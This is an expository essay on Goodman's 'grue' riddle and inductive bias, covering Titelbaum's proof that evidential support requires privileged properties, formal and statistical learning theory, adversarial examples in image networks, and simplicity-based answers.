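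In the last layer, fine-tuning made the human categories more convex in all six networks, by 27 percentage points on average. But that layer's agreement with people rose clearly in only two networks and fell clearly in two others, one of which ended up close to chance. The middle layers generally matched human judgements better than the last layer.

Fine-tuning can therefore make a category convex by rearranging the space around it, much as redrawing the hue axis did for "grue". A network might put all its strawberries in one convex region and still place raspberries, tomatoes and red buttons at distances that no person would choose, and its decisions about new kinds of photograph depend on those distances. When Dorszewski and colleagues instead adjusted the original networks' spaces to match human judgements, convexity rose in five of the six, but by only 3 points on average.

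### A restricted language for a robot

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that an engineer could avoid the problem of projectible predicates without solving it. His *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) starts from a puzzle of Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second sentence, so if instances confirm a generalization, the leaf seems to confirm that all ravens are black. Quine's answer was that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not.

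McCarthy observed that a baby who sees a black raven can't formulate the sentence about non-black things. He suggested giving a robot a similarly limited language for its hypotheses, in which some sentences have no such equivalent. The robot would also have a richer language, with the whole of logic, for reasoning about sentences in the limited one. He left open exactly what the limited language should contain.

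McCarthy also thought that Quine underestimated how much is innate. Quine treated a sense of similarity as innate but supposed that children have to learn where one apple ends and the next begins. McCarthy replied that children find "apple" easier than "yellow" and learn colour words late, despite their parents' efforts. This suggests that they already divide the world into objects before they learn to talk.

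McCarthy's proposal is an openly chosen inductive bias, and it can work well for a robot with a known job. But it is hard to decide what the robot's language should leave out. A language that can't combine a colour with a date excludes "grue", but it also stops a gardening robot from learning that maple leaves are green until autumn and red afterwards. McCarthy noted that science keeps discovering new projectible predicates, such as "positively charged", so a language fixed in advance could also leave a robot unable to state what it most needs to learn.

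### Patterns that people cannot see

Nobody writes a hypothesis language for a modern image network, and some of the features it learns are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that these features may be projectible too. His evidence comes from adversarial examples, images altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

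A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such errors come at least partly from patterns that people can't see but that carry real information about what is in a photograph. Researchers had first suspected accidental quirks of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images, with labels that matched the alterations and looked wrong to people, and the networks still classified ordinary photographs well. When they removed these patterns from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

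Buckner uses this result to argue against reading Quine too comfortably. Evolution gives people some reason to trust the predicates they find natural, but it doesn't show that other predicates fail. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people miss. Similarly, a network could detect real features of proteins that no biologist would think to name. AlphaFold won a leading competition in predicting the shapes of proteins in 2018, and Buckner speculated that it relied on complex patterns of this sort. Its successor won in 2020, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

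But useful prediction is not enough to show that a feature is real. We can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the sun was, but the flare was never part of the scene. Buckner calls such a feature an artifact, because it comes from the way a device processes its input. He recommends checking whether different learning methods find the same feature, and whether people can use it to change things as well as predict them. His first check resembles Jackson's worry about the boiled lobsters, since both concern whether the result depends on how someone obtained it.

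Later studies complicate both sides of the argument. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even with unlimited time, people did better than chance at choosing the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat. This suggests that people can perceive some of the patterns at least slightly. The same year, Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns Ilyas had studied were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. They concluded that the patterns were shortcuts tied to one method of training. By Buckner's first check, those patterns look more like lens flares than like the colours that only birds can see.

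## Titelbaum's proof that evidence needs privileged properties

If some properties are more natural than others, as Lewis thought, people can't find out which ones from evidence alone, Titelbaum (2010) argued in *Not Enough There There*. He proved that, beyond what follows by logic, evidence never supports one hypothesis over another unless something else has already given some properties a special status. His proof covers every theory that meets a few general conditions, while Goodman used "grue" against a handful of theories from his own time.

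### One formula, three answers

In *Symmetry and Evidential Support*, Titelbaum (2011) shows the problem on a small scale by applying a formula from Carnap's logic of induction to two emeralds.

The formula first gives equal probability to each overall pattern, regardless of which emerald is which. The single predicate "green" allows three patterns, so "both green", "exactly one green" and "neither green" each get 1/3. Either emerald could be the only green one, so the middle pattern splits into two cases with probability 1/6 each. The probability that the first emerald is green is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the probability that both are green is 1/3. Someone who finds that the first is green should then assign probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 to the second being green.

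The answer changes if the same formula starts from other predicates:

| Basic predicates | Probability that the next emerald is green, given that the first is |
|---|---|
| "Green" | 2/3 |
| A version of "grue", true of the first emerald if it is green and of the next if it is not | 1/3 |
| "The first is green" and "the two match", both said of the pair | 1/2 |

All three vocabularies can describe every possible outcome. Carnap and others later developed more refined formulas, but Titelbaum's proof shows that no formula can give the same sensible answer in every vocabulary.

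### What the proof assumes

Titelbaum writes *f*(*h*₁, *h*₂, *e*) for "the evidence *e* favours the hypothesis *h*₁ over the hypothesis *h*₂". He is interested in whether this relation could be objective, so that it depends only on the evidence and the hypotheses and not on who is considering them. It need not involve probabilities or rank every pair of hypotheses. He considers three conditions:

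- **Antisymmetry.** If *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂, it does not also favour *h*₂ over *h*₁.
- **Substantivity.** In at least one case, *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂ although the three are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true and the rest false. Without this condition, evidence might support nothing beyond what it entails.
- **Identical treatment of predicate permutations.** A predicate permutation swaps predicates throughout a set of sentences, for example by writing "blue" for "green" and "green" for "blue". If *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂, the same must hold for the three sentences that result from the swap.

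Under the last condition, only the logical structure of the sentences matters, not which properties they mention. Suppose that some swap turns *h*₁ into *h*₂ and *h*₂ into *h*₁ but leaves *e* unchanged. Then *e* cannot favour either hypothesis over the other, because if it favoured *h*₁ over *h*₂, it would also have to favour *h*₂ over *h*₁, which would violate antisymmetry.

Titelbaum's General Result is that no antisymmetric relation can be substantive and also treat predicate permutations identically.

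Titelbaum only requires a theory to work in languages that meet two conditions. The language must be able to express everything relevant to the case, and its basic sentences must be logically independent, so that there are no hidden entailments among them.

### Swapping the predictions

Suppose the first emerald is either green or not, and the next one is green, blue, red or yellow. This gives eight possibilities. The evidence *e* is that the first emerald is green. The hypothesis *h*₁ is that the next one is green, and *h*₂ is that the next one is blue.

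In English, *e* seems to have more in common with *h*₁, because the word "green" appears in both. But we can also describe the two emeralds with three predicates that apply to the pair:

- R: the first emerald is green.
- P: the next emerald is green or red.
- Q: the next emerald is blue or red.

| Colour of the next emerald | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Green | yes | no |
| Blue | no | yes |
| Red | yes | yes |
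| Yellow | no | no |

P and Q together identify the colour of the next emerald, so this vocabulary can express everything the English one could. In this vocabulary, *e* is "R", *h*₁ is "P and not Q", and *h*₂ is "Q and not P". Swapping P and Q turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves *e* unchanged. So if permuting predicates doesn't affect the favouring relation, the green emerald gives no more support to "the next is green" than to "the next is blue".

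P and Q look contrived, but someone who started with them would have to define "green" as "P and not Q", just as someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The swap also has the same effect as "grue", since it exchanges green and blue for the next emerald only.

The two hypotheses in this example exclude each other, so they are not fully independent. Titelbaum shows that the proof still works in such cases if *e* and both hypotheses can all be false together, as when a red emerald is followed by a yellow one. The proof does not directly cover a hypothesis and its denial, because one of them is always true.

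Titelbaum's appendix gives a recipe for constructing a suitable vocabulary for any independent *e*, *h*₁ and *h*₂. In outline:

1. List the basic possibilities and note which of the three sentences are true in each.
2. Take the possibilities in which *e* is true and exactly one hypothesis is true. Pair each one that fits *h*₁ with one that fits *h*₂. Do the same for the possibilities in which *e* is false.
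3. Introduce two predicates, F and G. In each pair, describe one possibility as F and not G, and its partner as G and not F. Use further predicates to tell the pairs apart.
4. Describe the possibilities in which both hypotheses are true, or only *e* is, as both F and G. Give any unused descriptions to the possibilities in which all three sentences are false.

Swapping F and G then exchanges the partners in every pair, so it turns each hypothesis into the other without affecting *e*.

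The pairing fails if one side has more possibilities than the other, as happens in one of Titelbaum's own examples. Someone draws a ball from a well-shaken urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, and the evidence is that the number is between 1 and 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are between 4 and 7. Among those five, 1 and 3 fit only "odd" and 4 fits only "between 4 and 7", so one of the odd numbers has no partner.

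We can supply a partner by splitting the 4 into two possibilities, a scratched ball and an unscratched one. Outside the evidence, 9 pairs with 6, and the recipe works. Counting the possibilities now also gives a tie, since three of the remaining six are odd (1, 3 and 5) and three are between 4 and 7 (the two versions of 4, and 5). Titelbaum calls his general technique "explode and gather". It assumes there is always another logically independent property to split with, such as a further decimal place in an object's mass.

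Most people would rightly object that a scratched 4 is less likely than a 1, but their objection relies on a belief about which possibilities to treat as equally likely, and that belief does not follow from logic. The strawberry learner faced the same choice when adding a seventh description changed the probabilities.

### Beyond formulas

Many philosophers concluded from "grue" only that no purely formal theory can capture induction. Titelbaum thinks it shows much more, because the condition about permutations doesn't mention formal theories. If evidence ever supports a prediction without entailing it, then the relation of support must distinguish between some properties that the evidence treats exactly alike. The proof applies whether people use a formula, look for the simplest theory or rely on trained judgement, because each method starts from evidence and hypotheses and ends with a verdict.

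Titelbaum illustrates this with a diagram of all possible worlds, in which a circle represents the evidence. The evidence rules out the worlds outside the circle but does not rank the worlds inside it. If worlds near the centre seem more probable than worlds near the edge, this is because of how someone arranged the diagram before drawing the circle.

This goes further than the familiar point that someone can always invent a rival theory to fit the same data, because Titelbaum lets his opponent choose both hypotheses. For the strawberry learner, they could be "the raspberry belongs to the kind" and "the strawberry on the blue plate belongs to the kind". The fifty photographs are compatible with both being true, either one alone, or neither, so by themselves they do not favour one over the other.

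The languages in the proof lack the words "all" and "some", and Titelbaum thinks the best objection starts there. Perhaps objective support appears only when the evidence has a more complex logical form. Anyone who makes this objection must accept that one green emerald never objectively favours a simple prediction about the next, and most defenders of objective support would not want to accept that.

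Hedden (2015), in *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, disputes the step from the proof to special properties. He argues that support may depend on how the parts of a proposition fit together, in which case no property has to be special in itself. He compares this to how strawberries go better with chocolate than salmon does, while salmon goes better with greens. This is a fair correction, and Titelbaum allows for it by speaking of special properties "or something equivalent". But a preference for some whole propositions over others must also come from somewhere other than the evidence.

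### Pedro's circle

Suppose that there are natural properties and that evidence supports projecting them. Titelbaum imagines Pedro, who accepts this and wants to know which of two hypotheses his evidence favours. To find out, Pedro needs a list of the natural properties. Nothing he observes entails that "green" is on the list, so he has to work out which list his evidence favours, and he can't do that without already having the list.

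Doing both jobs at once does not help Pedro, because any procedure he uses still takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict. By the General Result, if any of its verdicts go beyond entailment, the procedure must have favoured some properties before he looked at any evidence.

Some philosophers think such circles can be harmless. Pedro could start with his opinions about which properties are basic and about what supports what, and adjust each set to the other until they agree, as in Goodman's defence of induction. Titelbaum asks whether everyone who did this with the same evidence would reach the same result, whatever opinions they started with.

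If people with different starting points would not end up preferring the same predicate, then either the procedure is no guide to what the evidence favours, or what the evidence favours depends partly on the starting point. If they would, then Pedro must end up preferring the same predicate as someone whose starting list and opinions are the same as his, but with "grue" wherever he has "green". Since their starting points are symmetrical, the procedure itself must contain the preference, which Titelbaum proves as a corollary.

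Titelbaum allows that people with very different starting points can come to agree if they keep collecting evidence. But his argument concerns what a fixed body of evidence supports, and people have to make predictions with the evidence they have so far.

Lewis thought that words tend to refer to natural properties when their use leaves the meaning open, an idea philosophers call reference magnetism. Titelbaum replies that Pedro still can't simply trust the words he already has, because he would need to know which of them refer to natural properties. Chemists were in the same position in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier introduced the term "oxygen" as part of a theory meant to replace the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. "Phlogiston" was the older word, but there is no such substance. To choose between the two words, a chemist needed to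 know which theory the evidence supported.

### What each way out costs

Titelbaum's argument shows that three claims cannot all be true:

- Evidence objectively favours some hypotheses over others without entailing or refuting them.
- People can sometimes tell that it does.
- People can find out which properties are special only from evidence.

Someone who rejects the last claim holds that people can know which properties are special a priori, that is, without relying on experience. Excluding a few predicates that feel obviously wrong, such as "grue", is not enough, because people would need to know which properties belong on the list, and their intuitions about this have often been mistaken. For centuries, followers of Aristotle thought that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, a theory with the same two-part form as "grue". "Odourless"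 sounds like a natural property, but the chemicals that people can smell have almost nothing in common scientifically. Titelbaum argues that nobody has seriously explained how people could know the list a priori, though he does not claim to show that such knowledge is impossible.

Several philosophers have defended related views. Hedden holds that evidence supports a hypothesis to the degree that the hypothesis explains it well. The grue hypothesis implies that the unexamined emeralds are blue, so people would have seen blue ones if they had dug elsewhere. This makes the unbroken run of green look like an accident of where people dug, while the green hypothesis does not. Hedden's argument resembles Jackson's question about unexamined emeralds. On Hedden's view, people don't need a complete list of special properties, but they must still know a priori what makes an explanation good.

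Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, proposes giving more natural hypotheses higher priors (probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence). Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, points out that this method needs a measure of how simple a description is in a language of natural predicates, and that finding one is arguably an unsolved problem. Pruss (2026) raises an objection close to Pedro's problem. A main purpose of inquiry is to discover which concepts match the real divisions in nature. If the right priors already reflected those divisions, people would have to complete much of the inquiry before they began.

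Another option, which Titelbaum calls hard externalism, is that evidence does favour some hypotheses, but people can never tell when it does, except in cases of entailment. On this view, what the evidence favours depends on the true list of natural properties, and people reason well if their habits happen to match that list.

Titelbaum objects that this misdescribes the history of science. Kepler, Galileo and other followers of Copernicus were mistaken about the basic kinds of things in the sky, but Titelbaum thinks they could still tell that the evidence favoured their theory over Ptolemy's. He thinks people today can tell this too, although their list of natural properties is still imperfect.

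He also describes a chemist called Roxy, whose evidence favours neither oxygen nor phlogiston. She imagines a series of experiments and predicts that each will turn out as the oxygen theory implies. Since oxygen is a natural kind, hard externalists must count her predictions as justified. She can then conclude from the theory's many correct results that it is true, without having done any experiments. Titelbaum admits that externalists have replies to similar puzzles. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, defends a related idea. He argues that reliabilism, which ties justification to how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, can help to solve the problem of choosing priors.

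Titelbaum chooses to reject the claim that support is objective. On his view, whether evidence favours a hypothesis also depends on something about the person, such as their language, upbringing, biology or priors. With Carnap's formula, for example, one person could take their priors from the "green" row of the table and another from the "grue" row. After seeing a green emerald, the first gives a probability of 2/3 to the next one being green, and the second gives 1/3. Both have applied the rules of probability correctly, and neither can refute the other by pointing to the emerald. Strict rules still govern how a person revises a view in response to evidence, but the evidence does not determine which view they start from.

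The drawback is that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Titelbaum and Kopec defend this consequence in *Plausible Permissivism*, arguing that the usual objections either misunderstand the view or assume it is false. But Climenhaga still holds that support is a relation between propositions that does not depend on anyone's mind.

The drawback is most serious in Goodman's original case. If someone's priors favoured "grue" strongly enough, Titelbaum would have to say that that person could rationally expect blue emeralds after *t*. Goodman accepted much the same consequence for a community that had always projected "grue".

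### Norton's symmetry and the facts about gems

Norton also thinks that logical form alone cannot separate "green" from "grue", but he doesn't see this as a threat to induction in general. He distinguishes cases in which the two vocabularies are perfectly symmetrical from ordinary cases, in which they are not.

To show what perfect symmetry involves, Norton imagines that everything doubles in size overnight, every process takes twice as long, and all masses halve. If we leave gravity out, the laws of physics and the results of every measurement stay the same. Light from an emerald shifts from green to infrared, but every device for measuring colour changes to match. Norton thinks "everything doubled" and "nothing changed" then most likely describe the same world. Anyone who insists that they describe different worlds must appeal to a fact that neither description can express.

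He also describes a world in which emeralds are shaped like left hands, right hands, or spheres. Each emerald is in its own space, so nobody can carry a glove from one to another to compare them. Which hands to call "right" is therefore arbitrary in each space. "All emeralds are right-handed" and its grue-like rival, on which later emeralds are left-handed, state the same fact, that no emerald is a sphere.

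Real emeralds are different, because people can compare them. Norton points out that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but do not generally share properties like "grue". He thinks this fact justifies inferring from the examined emeralds that all emeralds are green. Our knowledge of the fact, in his view, rests on further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He calls this a material theory of induction.

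Titelbaum's proof does not need the perfect symmetry that Norton describes. "The next emerald is green" and "the next emerald is blue" are incompatible claims within one language, not two notations for the same fact, so Norton's treatment of the symmetrical cases does not apply to them.

They disagree about the fact that is supposed to break the symmetry. If the fact about gems covers unexamined emeralds, it makes green a good prediction for the next one, but people need induction to establish it. If it covers only examined gems, it is just more evidence, and even a thousand rubies of the same colour are logically compatible with a blue emerald. Titelbaum argues that adding such background information to *e* does not help, because the proof applies equally to the larger body of evidence.

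Titelbaum can also include all the observations behind Norton's further inductions in *e* and ask why they favour the ordinary conclusions over grue-like ones. Norton could answer that the facts justify each step even if nobody can infer all those facts from observations, but this would bring him close to hard externalism. Norton's theory still describes scientific practice well, since a gemologist who knows what gives crystals their colour has good reason to reject "grue".

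## A learner that guesses "all green" first

Titelbaum's proof concerns what a fixed body of evidence supports. Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, studies which ways of forming beliefs are sure to reach the truth if evidence keeps coming in. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) used it to argue that a learner who has seen only green emeralds should guess "all emeralds are green" rather than "all emeralds are grue". His argument does not treat "grue" as a defective word, and its conclusion is the same for people who speak of grue and bleen.

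### Counting changes of mind

Suppose that emeralds arrive one at a time and that each is green or blue. The learner knows that one of these hypotheses is true:

- All the emeralds are green.
- The first *n* emeralds are green and all later ones are blue, where *n* is some whole number from 1 upwards.

"A switch at 5" means that the first five emeralds are green and the rest are blue. Each switch hypothesis is a version of "all emeralds are grue", with the time *t* falling between two emeralds.

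After seeing each emerald, the learner either states one of the hypotheses or makes no guess. Schulte calls a learner reliable if it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever that is. The learner doesn't have to know that it has settled.

A learner that guesses "all green" until it sees a blue emerald is reliable. If the emeralds are all green, it is right from the start, and if a blue one turns up, it adopts the only hypothesis on the list that still fits. A learner that always expects the next emerald to be blue is unreliable because, if the emeralds are all green, it guesses a switch at 1, then a switch at 2, and so on forever.

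Reliability alone rules out very little, because a learner can guess anything for a while and still settle on the truth later. Wesley Salmon raised this objection to a similar defence of induction by his teacher, Hans Reichenbach. Someone could insist for the first thousand tosses that a coin always lands heads, then start estimating the probability of heads from the results. In the long run, they would get as close to the true value as someone who had used the results all along.

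Schulte therefore adds a second aim, changing one's mind as few times as possible. Suppose a learner starts by guessing a switch at 5. If the sixth emerald is green, that guess is wrong, and the learner moves to "all green". It has to make this move at some point, or it would never settle on the truth if all the emeralds were green. But a later blue emerald can then force a second change.

| What the emeralds are like | Changes of mind, starting with "all green" | Changes of mind, starting with a switch at 5 |
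|---|---|---|
| All green | 0 | 1 |
| A switch before 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A switch at 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A switch after 5 | 1 | 2 |

Schulte proves that the same thing can happen to any reliable learner that guesses a switch when it has seen only green emeralds. To be sure of changing its mind no more than once, a learner must either guess "all green" or make no guess until a blue emerald appears. A learner that follows this rule could still make no guess for the first million emeralds. Schulte shows that if the learner is also to reach the truth as early as it can, it has to guess from the start.

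Other problems have the same structure. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* gives the example of finding out whether an entity exists. A physicist who assumes that a particle does not exist until somebody detects it will change their mind at most once.

The argument compares worst cases. A learner that starts with a switch at 5 does better than one that starts with "all green" if there is a switch at 5, and the argument doesn't show that such a switch is unlikely. It supports guessing "all green" first to avoid unnecessary changes of mind, but it gives no evidence that the sixth emerald will be green. Someone betting on the sixth emerald could reasonably ask why the number of changes should matter.

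### How many patterns a class can fit

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of machine learning, leads to the same recommendation, based on a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is. Sterkenburg explains this measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024).

If every emerald is green or blue, there are 2ᵏ ways to colour *k* emeralds. A class shatters a set of emeralds if, for every way of colouring the set, some hypothesis in the class predicts exactly those colours. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any small sample, so a good fit is weak evidence that a hypothesis from the class will predict well.

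The dimensions for the emeralds are easy to work out:

- The class that contains only "all green" has a VC dimension of 0. It cannot shatter even one emerald, because it never predicts blue.
- The class that contains "all green" and every switch has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters the sixth emerald, for example, because "all green" predicts green and a switch at 5 predicts blue. It cannot shatter any two emeralds, because no hypothesis in it makes the earlier one blue and the later one green.

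Under this theory, a learner should prefer a class with a low VC dimension as long as it fits the data. It should therefore try "all green" first and consider the switch hypotheses only when a blue emerald appears. Schulte's argument leads to the same order, and the two theories also agree on a family of similar problems.

However, VC dimension gives this order only because of how we grouped the hypotheses. Any class with a single hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, including a class that contains only "a switch at 5". If we had begun with that class and added all the other hypotheses later, a learner following the theory would have tried a switch at 5 first. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a sequel with the same main title, makes the general point that the theory cannot determine how to divide hypotheses into classes, and that each division produces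 its own order of simplicity. Schulte's argument has the advantage of needing no such division.

Changing the vocabulary doesn't affect either theory, since a translated hypothesis still predicts the same colours. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Sterkenburg cites, noted that VC dimension does depend on what counts as one observation. Treating every two emeralds as one observation can lower the VC dimension, but it also halves the number of observations.

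The central theorem of statistical learning theory is that a class of hypotheses is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class is learnable if, with enough examples, a learner will probably find a hypothesis that predicts nearly as well as the best one in the class. The theorem assumes that the examples and the later test items are random draws from the same source.

Goodman's case violates this assumption. Suppose the first eighty of a hundred numbered emeralds are green and the last twenty are blue. If a learner draws one at random twenty times, putting it back each time, the probability of missing all the blue ones is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But a learner who examines the emeralds in order will see only green ones for the first eighty. Anyone's evidence before *t* likewise comes only from emeralds examined before *t*, so the theorem gives no guarantee about those examined later.

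### A list that favours "all grue"

Schulte's preference for "all green" must come from the list of allowed hypotheses, since it does not come from the words. We can check this by changing the list.

Let *t* fall between the fifth and sixth emeralds, so that "all grue" means a switch at 5. The new list contains "all grue" and, for every *n*, "grue up to *n* and bleen afterwards". Here are three of its members in terms of ordinary colours:

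| Hypothesis | Emeralds 1 to 5 | Emeralds 6 to 8 | Emeralds from 9 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grue | green | blue | blue |
| Grue up to 5, then bleen | green | green | green |
| Grue up to 8, then bleen | green | blue | green |

A learner that starts with "all grue" now changes its mind at most once, while one that starts with "all green" may have to change twice. It switches to "all grue" if the sixth emerald is blue, and must switch again if the ninth is then green. Both lists contain "all green" and "all grue", and the evidence after five green emeralds is the same, so the recommended guess differs only because of the other hypotheses on each list.

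David Chart published a riddle of this kind in 2000 and concluded that Schulte's approach does not resolve Goodman's problem. In his reply, Schulte accepted that his method selects "all grue" in Chart's case. He took this as proof that the method has no bias towards ordinary colour words, and said that whether it resolves Goodman's problem depends on what one takes the problem to be.

A learner could also allow every hypothesis on either list. To be sure of changing its mind at most once, it would then have to wait to guess until it had seen the sixth emerald. If it guessed "all green" after five, a blue emerald followed later by a green one could force two changes. If it guessed "all grue", a green emerald followed later by a blue one could do the same. But the sixth emerald is the first one examined after *t*, and Goodman wanted to know what to expect before seeing it.

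Once someone has fixed the list, Schulte's argument identifies the guess that minimizes the number of changes in the worst case, and speakers of both vocabularies have to accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) says that the theory aims to describe the best method for a given problem and set of goals, not a universal inductive method.

The argument answers Goodman only if there is a reason to use the first list. Swapping green and blue after the fifth emerald turns the first list into the second, so anyone who chooses between them has already treated the two colour schemes differently, as Titelbaum's proof requires. A jeweller might leave out "grue up to 8, then bleen" because nothing in the chemistry of emeralds could produce three blue ones and then green ones again. This is a good reason, but it also excludes a switch to blue after the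 fifth emerald, so the jeweller can reject "all grue" without counting changes of mind.

### Guarantees that depend on the class

If the learner allowed every sequence of colours, there would be no need to choose a list, but it would have no reason to predict one colour over the other, just as the strawberry learner without any bias could only guess. In Sterkenburg's version of the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning algorithm does badly in some situations where another does well.

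This is why he holds that the guarantees of learning theory are always relative to a chosen hypothesis class. He divides a learner's expected error into the error of the best hypothesis in the class and the extra error from failing to find that hypothesis. The guarantees limit only the extra error.

For the class that contains only "all green", the second part is zero, because there is only one hypothesis to choose. But if twenty of the hundred emeralds are blue, the first part is 20%. Sterkenburg points out that a learner who always preferred the simpler class would end up with a single hypothesis and nothing left to learn. Knowledge of the subject keeps the learner from going that far by suggesting which classes are likely to contain a good hypothesis.

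He thinks this kind of justification is still worth having, since everyone begins an inquiry with beliefs, and the useful question is how to improve them. This describes most scientists and engineers well. Such a justification helps less with Goodman's riddle, which asks why people are entitled to one of the beliefs they start with.

The no-free-lunch argument also applies to a learner that gets its preferences from earlier problems, as the learner in the marble example did when it discovered that bags are uniform. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by treating each earlier problem and its full solution as a single example. Those examples are compatible with every possible solution to the next problem, so a learner needs a bias even to choose among biases.

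Suppose each bag holds a first and a second marble, and each marble is black or white, which gives four possible bags. A learner empties ten bags and finds a matching pair in every one. If it began by treating all possible series of bags as equally likely, the eleventh bag is still equally likely to be any of the four, so the probability of another matching pair is 1/2, as it was at the start. Kemp and colleagues' learner did better because they had designed it to expect the bags in a stack to have something in common.

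Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution, which Quine used to explain why people's sense of similarity works. They imagine an infinite population in which every creature answers questions by a fixed rule and all possible rules are equally common. Each day the creatures face one question, and those that answer it wrongly die. After three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on a new question they do no better than chance. Selection can improve their predictions only if some rules were more common than others at the start. The researchers suggest that this was true in nature because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which favored rules that simple mechanisms can follow. If they are right, the earliest bias toward some rules came from chemistry rather than experience.

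For learners today, they propose preferring hypotheses that a short program can generate from the information the learner already has. They acknowledge that this preference depends on what information the learner starts with. A learner whose entire library described the world in terms of grue and bleen could generate "all grue" with a shorter program than "all green".

### Short descriptions

Many people's first answer to the riddle is that "all green" is simpler than "all grue". The usual way to make this precise is to count the symbols in the shortest description of each hypothesis.

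Learning theory gives good guarantees for small classes of hypotheses. Hypotheses with short descriptions form a small class, because there are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ strings of at most *L* binary digits, so the theory seems to support a preference for short descriptions. But Sterkenburg points out that the guarantees depend on the size of the class and not on the length of the descriptions, so a class of the same size made up of very complicated hypotheses would come with the same guarantees.

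Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18. An unknown function outputs 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and the learner must guess its output for 0. One class contains 361 straight-line formulas, including *y* = *x*, which predicts 0. Another contains 361 cubic formulas, one of which also fits all three examples but predicts 9. The classes are the same size, so size gives no reason to prefer 0 over 9.

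The length of a description also depends on the language, as Goodman's definitions of "green" and "grue" show, but the difference is limited. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A grue speaker can define "green" and "blue" once and then use them as English speakers do. If the definitions take 100 binary digits, they add only 0.01% to a theory a million digits long.

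The choice between "green" and "grue" therefore matters less as theories get larger. Some differences between languages do not shrink this way. For example, someone using a language that cannot express differential equations would have to replace Newton's mechanics with an enormous table of solutions.

But Goodman's riddle is about a very small theory, and the 100 digits account for the whole difference in length between the two hypotheses. If a learner halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra digit in its description, an English speaker starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of "all green", and a grue speaker starts with the same odds in favour of "all grue". Green emeralds examined before *t* fit both hypotheses, so they don't change these odds.

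### What an instrument can measure directly

Luigi Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* proposes limiting the languages used to measure simplicity. Without a limit, we could make any theory as short as we like by letting the symbol Ξ stand for a quantity that is zero exactly when the whole theory is true, and then writing the theory as "Ξ = 0".

Scorzato requires every theory to start from quantities that people can measure directly. A direct measurement of one quantity must give a central value with one unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C, for example, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". If an instrument measures several quantities at once, the possible values must form a convex region, as natural properties do in Gärdenfors's theory. Two formulations count as the same theory only if they are logically equivalent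 and their measurements are equally precise. A theory's complexity is the length of its shortest formulation.

An instrument that detects grue, such as Putnam's box with a colour sensor and a clock, does not meet this requirement. Suppose the box reports hues on the redrawn axis, which replaces each hue *h* with 360 − *h* for stones first examined after *t*. Somebody puts in a newly found stone with an ordinary hue of 140 ± 5, at a time too close to *t* for the clock to show whether *t* has passed. On the ordinary axis, the hue lies between 135 and 145. On the redrawn axis, the range of error splits into two separate intervals, 135 to 145 if *t* has not passed and 215 to 225 if it has.

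The makers of the box could report a single range from 135 to 225, but that would make the box less accurate than an ordinary colour meter. If they reported only one of the two short ranges, they would claim more precision than the box has. Scorzato allows that some unknown physical quantity might let a device detect grue directly. But a theory with that quantity would still need ordinary colour to describe the things that stay green, so it would be longer.

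Long after *t*, the box's sensor and clock also can't determine whether a green emerald found in a drawer is grue or bleen if nobody recorded when it was first examined. Scorzato makes a similar point about a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. Its supporters could shorten the theory by coining a word for "people, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld". But to use that word throughout history and science, they would need every survey on any subject to have included a question about Bielefeld.

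Scorzato's requirement separates "green" from "grue" without relying on the speaker's vocabulary. But it relies on what instruments will do at *t*, and before *t* nobody has taken a reading there. Someone who expected blue emeralds could also predict that ordinary colour meters will start to follow the redrawn axis at *t*. The range of error would then be unbroken on that axis and split on the ordinary one. Scorzato answers that this would take new laws of light, which make the theory longer. That is a good answer for anyone who already accepts the present laws, but all the evidence for those laws also comes from before *t*.

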